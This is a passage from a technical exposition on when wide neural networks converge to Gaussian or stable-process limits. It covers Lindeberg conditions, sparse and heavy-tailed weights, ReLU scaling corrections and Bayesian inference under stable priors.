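The activation $\phi(u)=\tan\big(\pi(\Phi(u)-\tfrac12)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, takes the values 1.8, 14 and 236 at $u=1$, 2 and 3, and grows like $u\,e^{u^2/2}$ for large $u$. If the first-layer preactivations have variance 1, the next preactivation has infinite variance even when the weights are Gaussian with variance $1/n$, and its typical size grows like $\sqrt n$.

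The growth conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The function $\phi(u)=e^u$ violates all of them, but $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]=e^{2K}$ is finite for every $K$. If we send the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting with the first, the ordinary central limit theorem applies at each step. The variances are finite but grow very quickly. With $C_W=1$, no biases and a first-layer variance of 1, they are 7.4 in the second layer and 2.6 million in the third.

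In the same network at finite width, a second-layer preactivation is Gaussian given the first layer, with variance $S=\frac1n\sum_j e^{2z_j}$, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z^{(2)})^2]=\mathbb{E}[e^{2S}]$. This expectation is infinite because $e^{2S}$ contains an exponential of an exponential of a Gaussian. The third-layer variance is therefore infinite at every finite width, although it is finite in the infinite-width limit.

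### A function that fails only in deeper layers

Between $e^u$ and the Cauchy construction lie functions that pass the check in some layers and fail it in others. Take $\phi(u)=e^{au^2}$ with $a>0$. For $z\sim N(0,K)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi K}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{2au^2-u^2/(2K)}\,du=(1-4aK)^{-1/2},$$

provided that $4aK<1$. Otherwise the factor $e^{2au^2}$ grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density falls, and the integral is infinite.

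Now let $a=0.2$ and $C_W=1$, with no biases and a first-layer variance of 1. In the first hidden layer $4aK=0.8$, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]=0.2^{-1/2}\approx2.24$. A network with one hidden layer therefore converges to a Gaussian process with output variance 2.24. In a second hidden layer, the preactivations have variance 2.24, so $4aK\approx1.79$ and the expectation is infinite. The tail of each unit's output falls roughly like $t^{-1.12}$, about as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's $t^{-1}$.

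For smaller $a$ the failure comes later or never:

| $a$ | Preactivation variance in hidden layers 1, 2, 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1, 1.25, 1.35 | The variance settles at 1.44 and every layer passes |
| 0.10 | 1, 1.29, 1.44 | Eleven hidden layers pass and the twelfth fails |
| 0.20 | 1, 2.24, infinite | The second hidden layer fails |

The threshold for $a$ follows from the recursion. If the variance converges, its limit $K$ satisfies $K=(1-4aK)^{-1/2}$, or equivalently $4a=1/K-1/K^3$. The right-hand side is largest at $K=\sqrt3$, so no such limit exists when $a$ exceeds $1/(6\sqrt3)\approx0.096$.

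Whether the variances stay finite depends on both the weight variance and the activation function. With $a=0.2$ and $C_W=\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$, the variance stays at 1 and every layer passes the check. A linear or polynomial bound on the activation function guarantees a finite expectation for every $K$, so we don't have to track the variance through the network.

### The Lindeberg condition

The classical theorem concerns a single sequence of variables, whose distribution stays the same as more of them enter the sum. A wide network has different weights at each width, so its sums belong to a more general setting. For each $n$, let $X_{n,1},\dots,X_{n,n}$ be independent with mean zero, and suppose that their variances add up to a total that tends to $\sigma^2>0$. In the 1920s the Finnish mathematician Jarl Lindeberg showed that the sum converges in distribution to $N(0,\sigma^2)$ if, for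 every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[X_{n,j}^2\,\mathbf 1\{|X_{n,j}|>\varepsilon\}\big]\to0.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the left-hand side is the part of the variance that comes from terms larger than $\varepsilon$. The condition is that this part vanishes for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Lindeberg's proof replaces the terms by Gaussian ones, one at a time, and the full proof for deep networks uses the same idea.

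If $X_{n,j}=Y_j/\sqrt n$, where every $Y_j$ has the same fixed distribution as $Y$, the sum in the condition equals $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbf 1\{|Y|>\varepsilon\sqrt n\}]$. This tends to zero whenever $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ is finite, so finite variance is all that needs checking. Hanin builds this into his setup by defining each weight as $\sqrt{C_W/n}$ times a draw from a fixed distribution.

When the distribution does change with $n$, Lyapunov's condition is often easier to verify than Lindeberg's. It requires that $\sum_j\mathbb{E}|X_{n,j}|^{2+\delta}\to0$ for some $\delta>0$, and it implies Lindeberg's because $X^2\le|X|^{2+\delta}/\varepsilon^{\delta}$ whenever $|X|>\varepsilon$. Balasubramanian and Ross assume that the absolute third moment of an output weight is at most a constant times $n^{-3/2}$. The sum over $n$ weights is then at most of order $n^{-1/2}$, so Lyapunov's condition holds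 with $\delta=1$ if the hidden outputs also have bounded third moments.

The Lindeberg condition implies that each term's share of the variance vanishes, but the converse is false. A term's share is an average over all draws of the network, so a term that is usually zero and occasionally large can have a tiny share and still dominate the sum in the draws where it is large. William Feller proved that when all the shares vanish, the sum converges to the Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ only if the Lindeberg condition holds.

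### A fixed number of connections per unit

Sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, provide an example. Suppose that in the standard network with one hidden layer, each output weight is nonzero with probability $c/n$ for a fixed $c$, and that the nonzero weights are Gaussian with variance $1/c$. Every weight then has variance $(c/n)(1/c)=1/n$, as before. The summands are independent, each has a share $1/n$ of the variance, and the output has variance 1 at every width.

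But the output unit has only about $c$ incoming connections, however many units the hidden layer contains. For large $n$, the number of connections follows a Poisson distribution with mean $c$, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. With $V\sim N(0,1/c)$, the left-hand side of the Lindeberg condition is

$$n\cdot\frac cn\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^2\phi(z)^2\,\mathbf 1\{|V\phi(z)|>\varepsilon\}\big],$$

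which does not depend on $n$ and so cannot tend to zero.

The effect is large. A summand is nonzero only if its weight is nonzero and its hidden unit is active, which has probability $c/(2n)$. The output is therefore exactly zero with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac{c}{2n}\Big)^n\to e^{-c/2}.$$

For $c=3$, the probability that the output is exactly zero tends to $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, as the width grows, and it is already about 22% at width 100. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 is exactly zero with probability 0. The fourth moment of the output is $3+18/c-3/n$, which approaches 9 for $c=3$, while that of a standard normal is 3.

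If the weights between hidden layers are sparse in the same way, zeros accumulate with depth. Let $p_\ell$ be the limiting probability that a preactivation in layer $\ell$ is exactly zero. By symmetry, half of the nonzero preactivations are positive, so a unit is active with probability $(1-p_\ell)/2$ and

$$p_{\ell+1}=e^{-c(1-p_\ell)/2},\qquad p_1=0.$$

With $c=3$, the output is zero with probability 31% for two hidden layers, and this probability approaches 42% as the depth grows. With $c\le2$, it approaches 1.

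Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study a family of networks that includes this case. Each hidden unit has its own random variance, shared by all of its outgoing weights. In one example, that variance is 1 with probability $2/n$ and 0 otherwise, so the weights into any single output are independent and sparse, like those above. They find that the number of active units is Poisson and the output is compound Poisson, meaning a sum of a Poisson number of independent terms.

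Their general result implies that, if the total variance of the weights entering a unit does not vanish, the limit in their model is Gaussian exactly when the largest of those weights tends to zero in probability. In the standard example the largest weight is about $\sqrt{2\ln n/n}$, or 0.04 at width 10,000. With $c=3$ it is the largest of about three Gaussian draws with standard deviation 0.58 at any width, so it does not tend to zero. Weights that stay large are an advantage for some purposes, and Lee and colleagues interpret the units with such weights as representing important hidden features.

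*Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) makes the width random. On a bounded region of inputs, the number of hidden units is a Poisson variable whose mean is proportional to a parameter $\lambda$. The infinite-width regime corresponds to $\lambda\to\infty$, which has the same role as letting $c$ grow above.

### Sparse networks that do become Gaussian

The Gaussian limit depends on the number of connections, not on the fraction of weights that are zero. If $c$ grows with $n$, the sum of the summands' fourth moments is $18/c\to0$, so Lyapunov's condition with $\delta=2$ holds and the output of the one-layer network becomes Gaussian. At width 100, removing half of the weights raises the output's fourth moment only from 3.15 to 3.33. At width 10,000 with $c=100$, the fourth moment is 3.18 even though 99% of the output weights are zero.

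Models of the brain use the same scaling. *Emergent tuning heterogeneity in cortical circuits is sensitive to cellular neuronal dynamics* (2025) describes a network of $N$ neurons in which each pair is connected with probability $K/N$ and connection strengths are proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. Here $K$ is the mean number of inputs per neuron. $N$ can be far larger than $K$, and the total input to a neuron is approximately Gaussian when $K$ is large.

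For deep networks, Nait Saada and colleagues prove a Gaussian limit under conditions that allow some sparse weight matrices, including ones whose nonzero entries form blocks before a random shuffle of rows and columns. In simulations, they either set each weight to zero with probability $1/2$ or used shuffled blocks that connect each unit to about a fifth of the layer below, so the number of connections per unit was proportional to the width. Over 10,000 random seven-layer networks with $\tanh$ activation, the histograms of a fifth-layer preactivation agreed closely with the predicted Gaussian at width 30.

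Their moment condition shows why a fixed $c$ is excluded. For every fixed vector $a$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^n a_jW_{ij}\Big|^8=\frac{C\,\|a\|^8}{n^4}$$

with a constant $C$. If $a$ selects a single weight, the eighth moment of that weight must be of order $n^{-4}$. With $c$ connections per unit, it is $105/(c^3n)$, which has the right order only if $c$ is proportional to $n$. The third-moment condition of Balasubramanian and Ross leads to the same requirement. Neither theorem therefore covers a network with, say, $\sqrt n$ connections per unit, although Lyapunov's condition settles the case of one hidden layer.

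### Infinite variance with a Gaussian limit

A finite variance is necessary for a Gaussian limit under the usual $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, but some distributions with infinite variance have a Gaussian limit under a slightly different scaling. The standard example is Student's $t$ distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, for which $P(|T|>t)$ is close to $1/t^2$ for large $t$. With 3 degrees of freedom, the variance is finite and the ordinary central limit theorem applies. With 1, the distribution is Cauchy.

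Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks*, treat this borderline case together with finite variance. For weights $W$ with a symmetric distribution, they define

$$\widetilde L(t)=\int_0^t y\,P(|W|>y)\,dy$$

and divide the sum by $a_n$, the smallest $t$ for which $\widetilde L(t)/t^2\le1/n$. If the variance is finite, $\widetilde L(t)$ tends to half of it and $a_n$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$. For the $t$ distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, $\widetilde L(t)$ grows like $\ln t$, so $a_n$ is close to $\sqrt{(n\ln n)/2}$.

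In the standard example with one hidden layer, the output therefore converges in distribution to a standard normal variable when the output weights are $T_j/\sqrt{n\ln n}$. The output's variance is infinite at every finite width, which illustrates Nobel's warning that convergence in distribution does not imply convergence of moments. With the usual factor $1/\sqrt n$, the typical size of the output would instead grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Widening the network from 100 to 10,000 units multiplies this by only about 1.4, so a simulation could easily miss the divergence.

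Sums of independent copies of a mean-zero variable $W$ can have a Gaussian limit even when the variance is infinite, provided it diverges slowly enough. The limit exists under some scaling if and only if the truncated variance $U(t)=\mathbb{E}[W^2\,\mathbf 1\{|W|\le t\}]$ satisfies $U(2t)/U(t)\to1$. The $t$ distribution with 2 degrees of freedom meets this condition because its $U(t)$ grows like $2\ln t$. The Cauchy distribution fails it because its $U(t)$ grows in proportion to $t$. The activation function can also make the variance diverge slowly. If $\phi(u)=e^{au^2}$ and $4aK=1$, the truncated variance of $\phi(z)$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln t}$, which meets the condition.

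### Biases and the first layer

The bias is one of two parts of the network that lie outside the sum over a wide layer, so increasing the width does not make it Gaussian. By a theorem of Harald Cramér, a sum of two independent variables is normal only if both are normal, so a fixed non-Gaussian bias on the output always leaves the output non-Gaussian. If the standard example has an output bias of $\pm1$ with equal probability, the limit is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at $1$ and $-1$. For the same reason, Jung and colleagues require their biases to follow the limiting type of distribution already, while their weights only need tails of the right kind.

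Biases on hidden units have a milder effect, because the next layer sums over those units. If each hidden unit in the standard example has a bias of $\pm1$ and the output has no bias, the output is still Gaussian in the limit, but its kernel differs from the one for Gaussian biases of variance 1. At two orthogonal inputs, the correlation of the outputs is 0.590 for the two-valued biases and 0.609 for the Gaussian ones.

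The other part is the first layer, where a non-Gaussian weight distribution changes the kernel, as the earlier example with two-valued weights showed. Having many input coordinates makes the preactivations nearly Gaussian only if the input is spread over them. The terms of $\sum_k W_kx_k$ have variances proportional to $x_k^2$, so the Lindeberg condition fails if one coordinate keeps a fixed share of $\sum_kx_k^2$ as $n_0$ grows. Categories, for example, are often encoded as vectors with a single nonzero entry. With weights $\pm1/\sqrt{n_0}$ and that entry equal to $\sqrt{n_0}$, each first-layer preactivation is $\pm1$, however many coordinates the input has. Two different categories then have outputs with correlation 0.5, as in the earlier example.

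Nait Saada and colleagues treat the first layer separately for a related reason. Their weights can depend on each other as long as the dependence fades as the matrix grows, but only one dimension of the first weight matrix grows with the width. They therefore give that layer independent Gaussian weights, and note that independent rows would be enough but would make the kernel more complicated.

The first-layer weights enter the sum only through $\phi$, so they do not need a finite variance if $\phi$ is bounded. Jung and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous, bounded activation functions and let each layer have its own type of tail. If $\phi$ is $\tanh$, the first-layer weights are Cauchy and the weights above them have finite variance, the preactivations still become Gaussian from the second layer on. With ReLU, the same first layer gives $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]=\infty$, and the preactivations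 no longer have a Gaussian limit.

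## What the limit is when the weights have infinite variance

When the output weights have tails too heavy for a Gaussian limit, the output of a wide network can still converge under a different scaling. The limit is then one of the stable laws, which include the Gaussian and the Cauchy distribution.

### Stable laws and their scaling

A random variable $X$ has a symmetric stable law with index $\alpha$, where $0<\alpha\le2$, and scale $\sigma>0$ if

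$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\mathrm{i}tX}]=e^{-\sigma^\alpha|t|^\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=2$ this is the normal distribution with variance $2\sigma^2$, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the Cauchy distribution. The density has no simple formula for most other values of $\alpha$, so proofs use the characteristic function.

Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent and stable with index $\alpha$ and scale 1. Multiplying their characteristic functions shows that $\sum_j\theta_jX_j$ is stable with the same index and with scale $(\sum_j|\theta_j|^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$. The plain sum therefore has scale $n^{1/\alpha}$, and dividing it by $n^{1/\alpha}$ restores the original distribution exactly. The divisor is $\sqrt n$ for the normal distribution and $n$ for the Cauchy distribution, so the average of a thousand Cauchy variables is as spread out as a single one.

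For $\alpha<2$ the tails fall like a power of $x$:

$$P(|X|>x)\approx C_\alpha\,\sigma^\alpha x^{-\alpha},$$

where $C_\alpha$ is a constant with $C_1=2/\pi$. Consequently $\mathbb{E}|X|^p$ is finite only for $p<\alpha$, and the variance is infinite. The tails also explain the scaling. Among $n$ draws with $\sigma=1$, the expected number larger in size than $c\,n^{1/\alpha}$ is about $C_\alpha c^{-\alpha}$ whatever $n$ is, so the largest draw is about as large as the whole sum. With normal draws, by contrast, the largest is negligible next to the typical size of the sum.

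Boris Gnedenko and Andrey Kolmogorov's generalized central limit theorem extends this to other distributions. If $X$ is symmetric and $P(|X|>x)$ is close to a constant times $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$, with $\alpha<2$, then the sum of $n$ independent copies of $X$, divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$, converges to a stable law with index $\alpha$. For example, $X$ can have Student's $t$ distribution with $\alpha$ degrees of freedom. If the tail has an additional logarithmic factor, the divisor must include one too.

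### The limit for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer and no output bias, and let its output weights be $V_j/n^{1/\alpha}$, where the $V_j$ are independent and stable with index $\alpha$ and scale 1. Given the hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of stable variables, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathrm{i}tf(x)}\,\big|\,z_1,\dots,z_n\big]=\exp\Big(-|t|^\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n|\phi(z_j(x))|^\alpha\Big).$$

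The hidden units are independent, so if $\mathbb{E}|\phi(z(x))|^\alpha$ is finite, the average in the exponent converges to this expectation by the law of large numbers. The exponential lies between 0 and 1, so its mean over hidden layers also converges. The limiting output is therefore stable with index $\alpha$ and scale $(\mathbb{E}|\phi(z(x))|^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$.

If the output weights in the standard example with one hidden layer are Cauchy with scale $1/n$ instead of Gaussian, the output converges to a Cauchy variable with scale $\mathbb{E}\,\phi(z)=1/\sqrt\pi\approx 0.564$. At width 100, the output given the hidden layer is exactly Cauchy, and its scale has a standard deviation of about 0.08 across networks.

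For several inputs, the same calculation with $\sum_kt_k\phi(z_j(x_k))$ in place of $t\,\phi(z_j(x))$ gives the joint characteristic function

$$\exp\Big(-\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\sum_kt_k\,\phi(z(x_k))\Big|^\alpha\Big).$$

A random function whose values at finitely many inputs always have such a joint stable law is a stable process. For $\alpha=2$, the square expands into pairwise products whose coefficients are all given by the kernel. For $\alpha<2$, no such expansion exists, and the process has no covariance. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) quotes Neal as saying he knew of "no simple way to characterize the distributions over functions" that these weights produce.

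The sign-function network from the one-layer section shows how different the dependence is. At two orthogonal inputs, the signs of a hidden unit agree with probability 1/2. Let $A$ be the total contribution to $f(x)$ of the units whose signs agree, and $B$ that of the units whose signs disagree. Then

$$f(x)=A+B,\qquad f(x')=A-B,$$

and $A$ and $B$ are independent in the limit. With Gaussian output weights, $A+B$ and $A-B$ are independent too. With Cauchy weights, a large value of $A+B$ almost always comes from just one of $A$ and $B$. Among networks with $f(x)=100$, about 99% have $|f(x')|>50$, an event with probability 1.3% over all networks. The sign of $f(x')$ remains close to a coin toss.

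### One unit's share of the output

The sign function also makes a single hidden unit's contribution easy to measure, because each summand has the same magnitude as its output weight. The table gives the largest squared summand as a share of the sum of squares, averaged over random networks.

| Output weights | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 7.7% | 0.16% |
| Cauchy | about 63% | about 63% |

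With $\alpha=1.5$, the average share tends to about 40%. Widening a Cauchy network adds many tiny weights but leaves the average number of large ones nearly unchanged. At any large width, about six output weights on average exceed 0.1 in size. In a Gaussian network of width 10,000, where the weights have standard deviation 0.01, a weight of 0.1 is ten standard deviations from the mean.

Neal noticed this difference in the 1990s and saw it as an advantage of stable weights, since a unit that keeps a share of the output can represent a "hidden feature" of the data. In his simulations with $t$-distributed weights, the sampled functions had large jumps. With sign units, these jumps occur because the function steps by twice the output weight wherever a unit's preactivation changes sign. Under Gaussian weights all the steps are small, while under Cauchy weights a few are as large as the function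 itself.

The jumps require sharp hidden units as well as heavy-tailed output weights. A $\tanh$ unit with first-layer weight $u$ switches from $-1$ to $1$ over a distance of order $1/|u|$. If the first-layer weights are Gaussian, the dominant unit usually contributes a gentle slope. If they also follow a stable distribution with infinite variance, some units switch abruptly and the function appears to jump, even though $\tanh$ is smooth.

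### The extra logarithm for ReLU

Any bounded activation function satisfies $\mathbb{E}|\phi(z)|^\alpha<\infty$. ReLU does too when the first-layer weights are Gaussian. If those weights are stable with the same index $\alpha$ as the output weights, the preactivation $z$ is also stable with index $\alpha$, and the expectation is infinite for ReLU.

It only just diverges. When $z$ has scale 1, the variable $\max(z,0)^\alpha$ exceeds $u$ with probability close to $C_\alpha/(2u)$, and integrating $1/u$ gives a logarithm. A law of large numbers for variables with such tails states that

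$$\frac{1}{n\ln n}\sum_{j=1}^n\max(z_j,0)^\alpha\;\to\;\frac{C_\alpha}{2}\quad\text{in probability.}$$

Dividing the output sum by $(n\ln n)^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $n^{1/\alpha}$ therefore gives a stable limit with scale $(C_\alpha/2)^{1/\alpha}$. For Cauchy weights the scale is $1/\pi$. In the Gaussian case, the divisor is $\sqrt n$ for both ReLU and $\tanh$.

Jung and colleagues show that the usual scaling by $n^{1/\alpha}$ fails for weights that satisfy $P(|W|>t)=t^{-\alpha}$ for $t\ge1$. The product of an output weight and a ReLU output then exceeds $z$ in size with probability exactly $\frac12z^{-\alpha}(1+\alpha\ln z)$, and they conclude that the correct divisor grows faster than $n^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, the correct divisor is about 340 at width 100 and 60,000 at width 10,000. Dividing by $n$ instead would let the typical output grow from 3.4 to 6.0 between those widths.

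Convergence to the corrected limit is also slow. With Cauchy weights, the average of $\max(z_j,0)$ is $1/\pi$ times the sum of $\ln n$ and a random term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The relative error therefore falls only like $1/\ln n$, and $\ln n$ just doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, as the width $n$ goes from 100 to 10,000.

Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*, prove the limit for one hidden layer at several inputs. Their formula for the joint distribution has a striking consequence. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and no biases, it is the distribution of the function

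$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d\big(A_i\max(x_i,0)+B_i\max(-x_i,0)\big),$$

where the $A_i$ and $B_i$ are $2d$ independent stable variables with scale $(C_\alpha/2)^{1/\alpha}$. The logarithm comes from hidden units with very large preactivations. In such a unit one first-layer weight usually dwarfs the others, so the unit responds to a single coordinate. The limiting function has no jumps, and it bends only where a coordinate crosses zero. This is a much poorer family of functions than the Gaussian process that Gaussian weights give.

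The extra logarithm is one case of a wider classification in *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (Bordino, Favaro and Fortini, 2023). Suppose that $\phi(u)$ grows like $|u|^\gamma$, the first-layer weights have index $\alpha_0$ and the output weights have index $\alpha_1$.

| Growth of $\phi$ | Index of the limit | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma<\alpha_0/\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_1$ | $n^{1/\alpha_1}$ |
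| $\gamma=\alpha_0/\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_1$ | $(n\ln n)^{1/\alpha_1}$ |
| $\gamma>\alpha_0/\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_0/\gamma$ | $n^{\gamma/\alpha_0}$ |

In the last row, the hidden outputs have heavier tails than the output weights, so they determine the limit. With $\phi(u)=u^3$ and Cauchy weights throughout, the output has index 1/3 after one hidden layer and 1/9 after two. At index 1/9, multiplying the threshold $x$ by 1,000 only about halves the probability that the output exceeds it.

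For ReLU, Bordino and colleagues give the scale as $(\alpha C_\alpha/2)^{1/\alpha}$, which matches the result above only at $\alpha=1$. The two differ because Bordino and colleagues evaluate the logarithm in the tail at $n$. The sum is of order $n^{1/\alpha}$, up to logarithms, so the logarithm at that size is approximately $\ln(n^{1/\alpha})=(\ln n)/\alpha$, and the $1/\alpha$ cancels the factor $\alpha$.

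### Deep networks and who proved what

Neal gave a preliminary treatment of these limits for networks with one hidden layer. Der and Lee (2005) proved in *Beyond Gaussian Processes* that such networks converge to a stable process. Their theorem covers output weights that are stable or whose tails are close to a constant times $x^{-\alpha}$.

For deep networks, Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, send all the widths to infinity together. Every weight and bias is stable with the same index $\alpha$, with scales $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ before the division by $n^{1/\alpha}$. The limiting scale $\sigma_\ell$ of the preactivations in layer $\ell$ follows the recursion

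$$\sigma_{\ell+1}^\alpha=\sigma_b^\alpha+\sigma_w^\alpha\,\mathbb{E}|\phi(z)|^\alpha,\qquad z\text{ stable with index }\alpha\text{ and scale }\sigma_\ell.$$

This is the variance recursion with $\alpha$ in place of 2. The formula for the characteristic function given the layer below is also unchanged. But from the second hidden layer on, the units are dependent, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply to the average. The proof must handle that dependence, as proofs of the Gaussian limit do. It also assumes that $\phi$ grows more slowly than linearly, which excludes ReLU even at $\alpha=2$.

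Jung and colleagues filled in a step of this proof and extended the theorem to weights whose tails resemble those of a stable distribution, with widths that may grow at different rates. They assume that $\phi$ is bounded, but for exactly stable weights they need only that it grows no faster than $|u|^\beta$, with $\beta<\alpha_{\ell-1}/\alpha_\ell$ for every layer above the first, where $\alpha_\ell$ is the index of layer $\ell$. ReLU therefore satisfies this condition if the index falls from each layer to the next, because each layer's preactivations then have light enough tails for the weights above them. For example, the indices could be 2, 1.5 and 1 from input to output.

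Bordino and colleagues cover deep ReLU networks whose layers all have the same index, but only at a single input and in the layer-by-layer limit. Each layer then multiplies the scale by a constant, which is $1/\pi$ for Cauchy weights of scale 1 and no biases. The activation function $\pi\max(u,0)$ would keep the scale fixed, as the factor $\sqrt2$ does in the standard example. In their 2022 paper, Favaro and colleagues describe the extension to several inputs as easy in the layer-by-layer limit and leave the joint limit open.

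| | Hidden layers | Activation function | Widths grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der and Lee | one | roughly, slower than linear | one width only |
| Favaro and colleagues, 2020 | any number | slower than linear | together |
| Jung and colleagues | any number | bounded, with extensions | together, at any rates |
| Favaro and colleagues, 2022 | one | ReLU | one width only |
| Bordino and colleagues | any number | any power growth | one layer at a time |

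Little is known about how fast these limits arrive. Celli is aware of only one result on the convergence rate for stable weights.

### How smooth the sampled functions are

All of these theorems concern finite sets of inputs, so they cannot settle whether the limiting function jumps. *Wide Stable Neural Networks* (Soto, 2024) proves convergence of whole functions on a bounded region for activation functions that grow more slowly than linearly. The proof uses spaces of functions with fractional smoothness. Roughly, a function belongs to such a space if the $p$-th powers of its differences $|f(x)-f(y)|$, weighted more heavily for nearby points, have a finite integral. The exponent $p$ must be smaller than $\alpha$ because a stable variable has no finite moment of order $\alpha$.

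The theorem also requires $\alpha>d/(d+1)$ if $\phi$ is Lipschitz and the inputs have $d$ coordinates. Cauchy weights, which have $\alpha=1$, satisfy this for every $d$. When $d=10$, $\alpha$ must exceed $10/11\approx0.91$.

In one dimension with a Lipschitz $\phi$, the limiting functions are continuous whenever $\alpha>1$. The apparent jumps in plots for $\alpha=1.5$ are therefore steep but continuous changes. The theorem does not establish whether the limiting functions are continuous for Cauchy weights, and Soto thinks a comparable degree of continuity is unlikely, based on simulations.

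Convergence of whole functions is useful in Bayesian statistics. If the likelihood of the data depends continuously on the function, and some mild further conditions hold, the posterior of a finite network converges to the posterior of the limiting process as the network widens. A statistician can therefore make an already wide network wider without changing the results much.

### Why some researchers want this limit

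Infinite-variance weights are proposed mainly to avoid two limitations of the Gaussian limit. A Gaussian process with continuous sample functions is a poor prior for data with abrupt changes, such as prices. Its kernel is also fixed in advance, so the data cannot change which inputs count as similar. Some studies have also found heavy-tailed weights in trained networks, although in practice networks are rarely initialized with infinite-variance weights.

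Lee and colleagues object that the Gaussian limit makes the different outputs of a network independent. Heavy-tailed stable weights alone do not fix this if all the weights are independent, because the 2020 theorem of Favaro and colleagues also gives independent outputs.

The kernel becomes random, both in Bayesian inference and in training by gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel measures how a gradient step on one example changes the output at another. At initialization, it converges to a fixed function for Gaussian weights and the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling. For ReLU networks with stable weights, Favaro and colleagues showed in 2022 that it converges, after rescaling, to a random matrix with stable index $\alpha/2$. Gradient descent still drives the training error to zero exponentially fast, with high probability, if the training inputs are linearly independent and of length 1. It remains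 open whether the trained network matches a kernel regression with that random kernel, because the part of the kernel that comes from the first-layer weights might keep changing during training.

### Bayesian inference and its cost

Gaussian-process prediction needs only a covariance matrix, which a stable process does not have. Loría and Bhadra restore one by conditioning on extra random variables. For $\alpha<2$,

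$$e^{-|t|^\alpha}=\int_0^\infty e^{-t^2s}\,p(s)\,ds,$$

where $p$ is the density of a positive stable variable $S$ with index $\alpha/2$. A symmetric stable variable is therefore a Gaussian variable with variance $2S$, and given $S$ the usual formulas apply.

Their 2023 paper treats one hidden layer of sign units with Gaussian first-layer weights. On $N$ data points each hidden unit produces a pattern of $N$ signs, and units with the same pattern contribute to the output in fixed proportions. The two-input example above has two patterns, up to an overall sign, with total contributions $A$ and $B$. In general, Loría and Bhadra write the covariance matrix of the observations as

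$$Q=\sigma^2I+\sum_\ell s_\ell\,q_\ell^{2/\alpha}\,\tau_\ell\tau_\ell^{\top},$$

where $\tau_\ell$ is a pattern, $q_\ell$ its probability, $s_\ell$ an independent positive stable variable and $\sigma^2$ now the variance of the observation noise. Given the $s_\ell$, prediction is ordinary Gaussian-process regression. A Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which draws a long sequence of random samples, then averages over their posterior. At $\alpha=2$ every $s_\ell$ equals 1 and the matrix is fixed. For $\alpha<2$ the data can favour some patterns over others, which is how the model learns features. In experiments with one and two input dimensions, the method predicted functions with jumps better than Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks did.

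Computing the sum takes most of the work. Hyperplanes can split $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in about $N^d$ ways, and each split adds an $N\times N$ matrix to the sum, so the number of operations grows like $N^{d+2}$. For 100 data points, that is about $10^8$ operations with two input coordinates and $10^{24}$ with ten, compared with $10^6$ for ordinary Gaussian-process regression.

Loría and Bhadra (2024) avoid the enumeration in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* by changing the prior so that the weights in each layer above the first share one random scale. Given the scales, a layer-by-layer kernel formula like Cho and Saul's applies, and the method extends to deep networks.

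For a deep network with independent stable weights, even the limiting distribution requires simulation. Favaro and colleagues (2020) propose drawing $M$ samples of a layer's preactivations at all the training and test inputs and using them to approximate the distribution of the next layer. From the second layer on, drawing the samples takes on the order of $M^2$ operations per layer, and the approximation errors can accumulate with depth.

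## Why the terms are not independent in deeper layers

The proofs for one hidden layer rely on the hidden units being independent, which follows from their sharing no parameters. This independence holds only in the first hidden layer. Units in the second layer have separate weights, but they all receive the outputs of the same random first layer, which makes them dependent at finite width. The best-known argument for deep networks avoids this problem by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time.

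### The induction from layer to layer

In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee and colleagues extend Neal's argument by induction, again assuming that the weights have finite variance. Suppose that the preactivations in layer $\ell$ are Gaussian processes with kernel $K^{(\ell)}$, and that different units are independent. The summands of a preactivation in the next layer are then independent and identically distributed with mean zero, so by the multivariate central limit theorem the values of $z^{(\ell+1)}_i$ at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as $n_\ell$ grows. Different units in layer $\ell+1$ have covariance zero, so they are independent in the limit. Layer $\ell+1$ therefore satisfies both assumptions, and the argument repeats up to the output. It can start at the first layer, whose units are exactly Gaussian and independent when the parameters are Gaussian.

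People often give the argument only in outline. In the lecture slides *Wide, Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Bahri (2019), one of the paper's authors, assumes a Gaussian process in the layer below, notes that the units are independent, and applies the central limit theorem, without mentioning how the widths grow. The paper sends $n_1$ to infinity first, then $n_2$, and so on, so that each layer receives inputs that are already exactly Gaussian.

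### The kernel recursion

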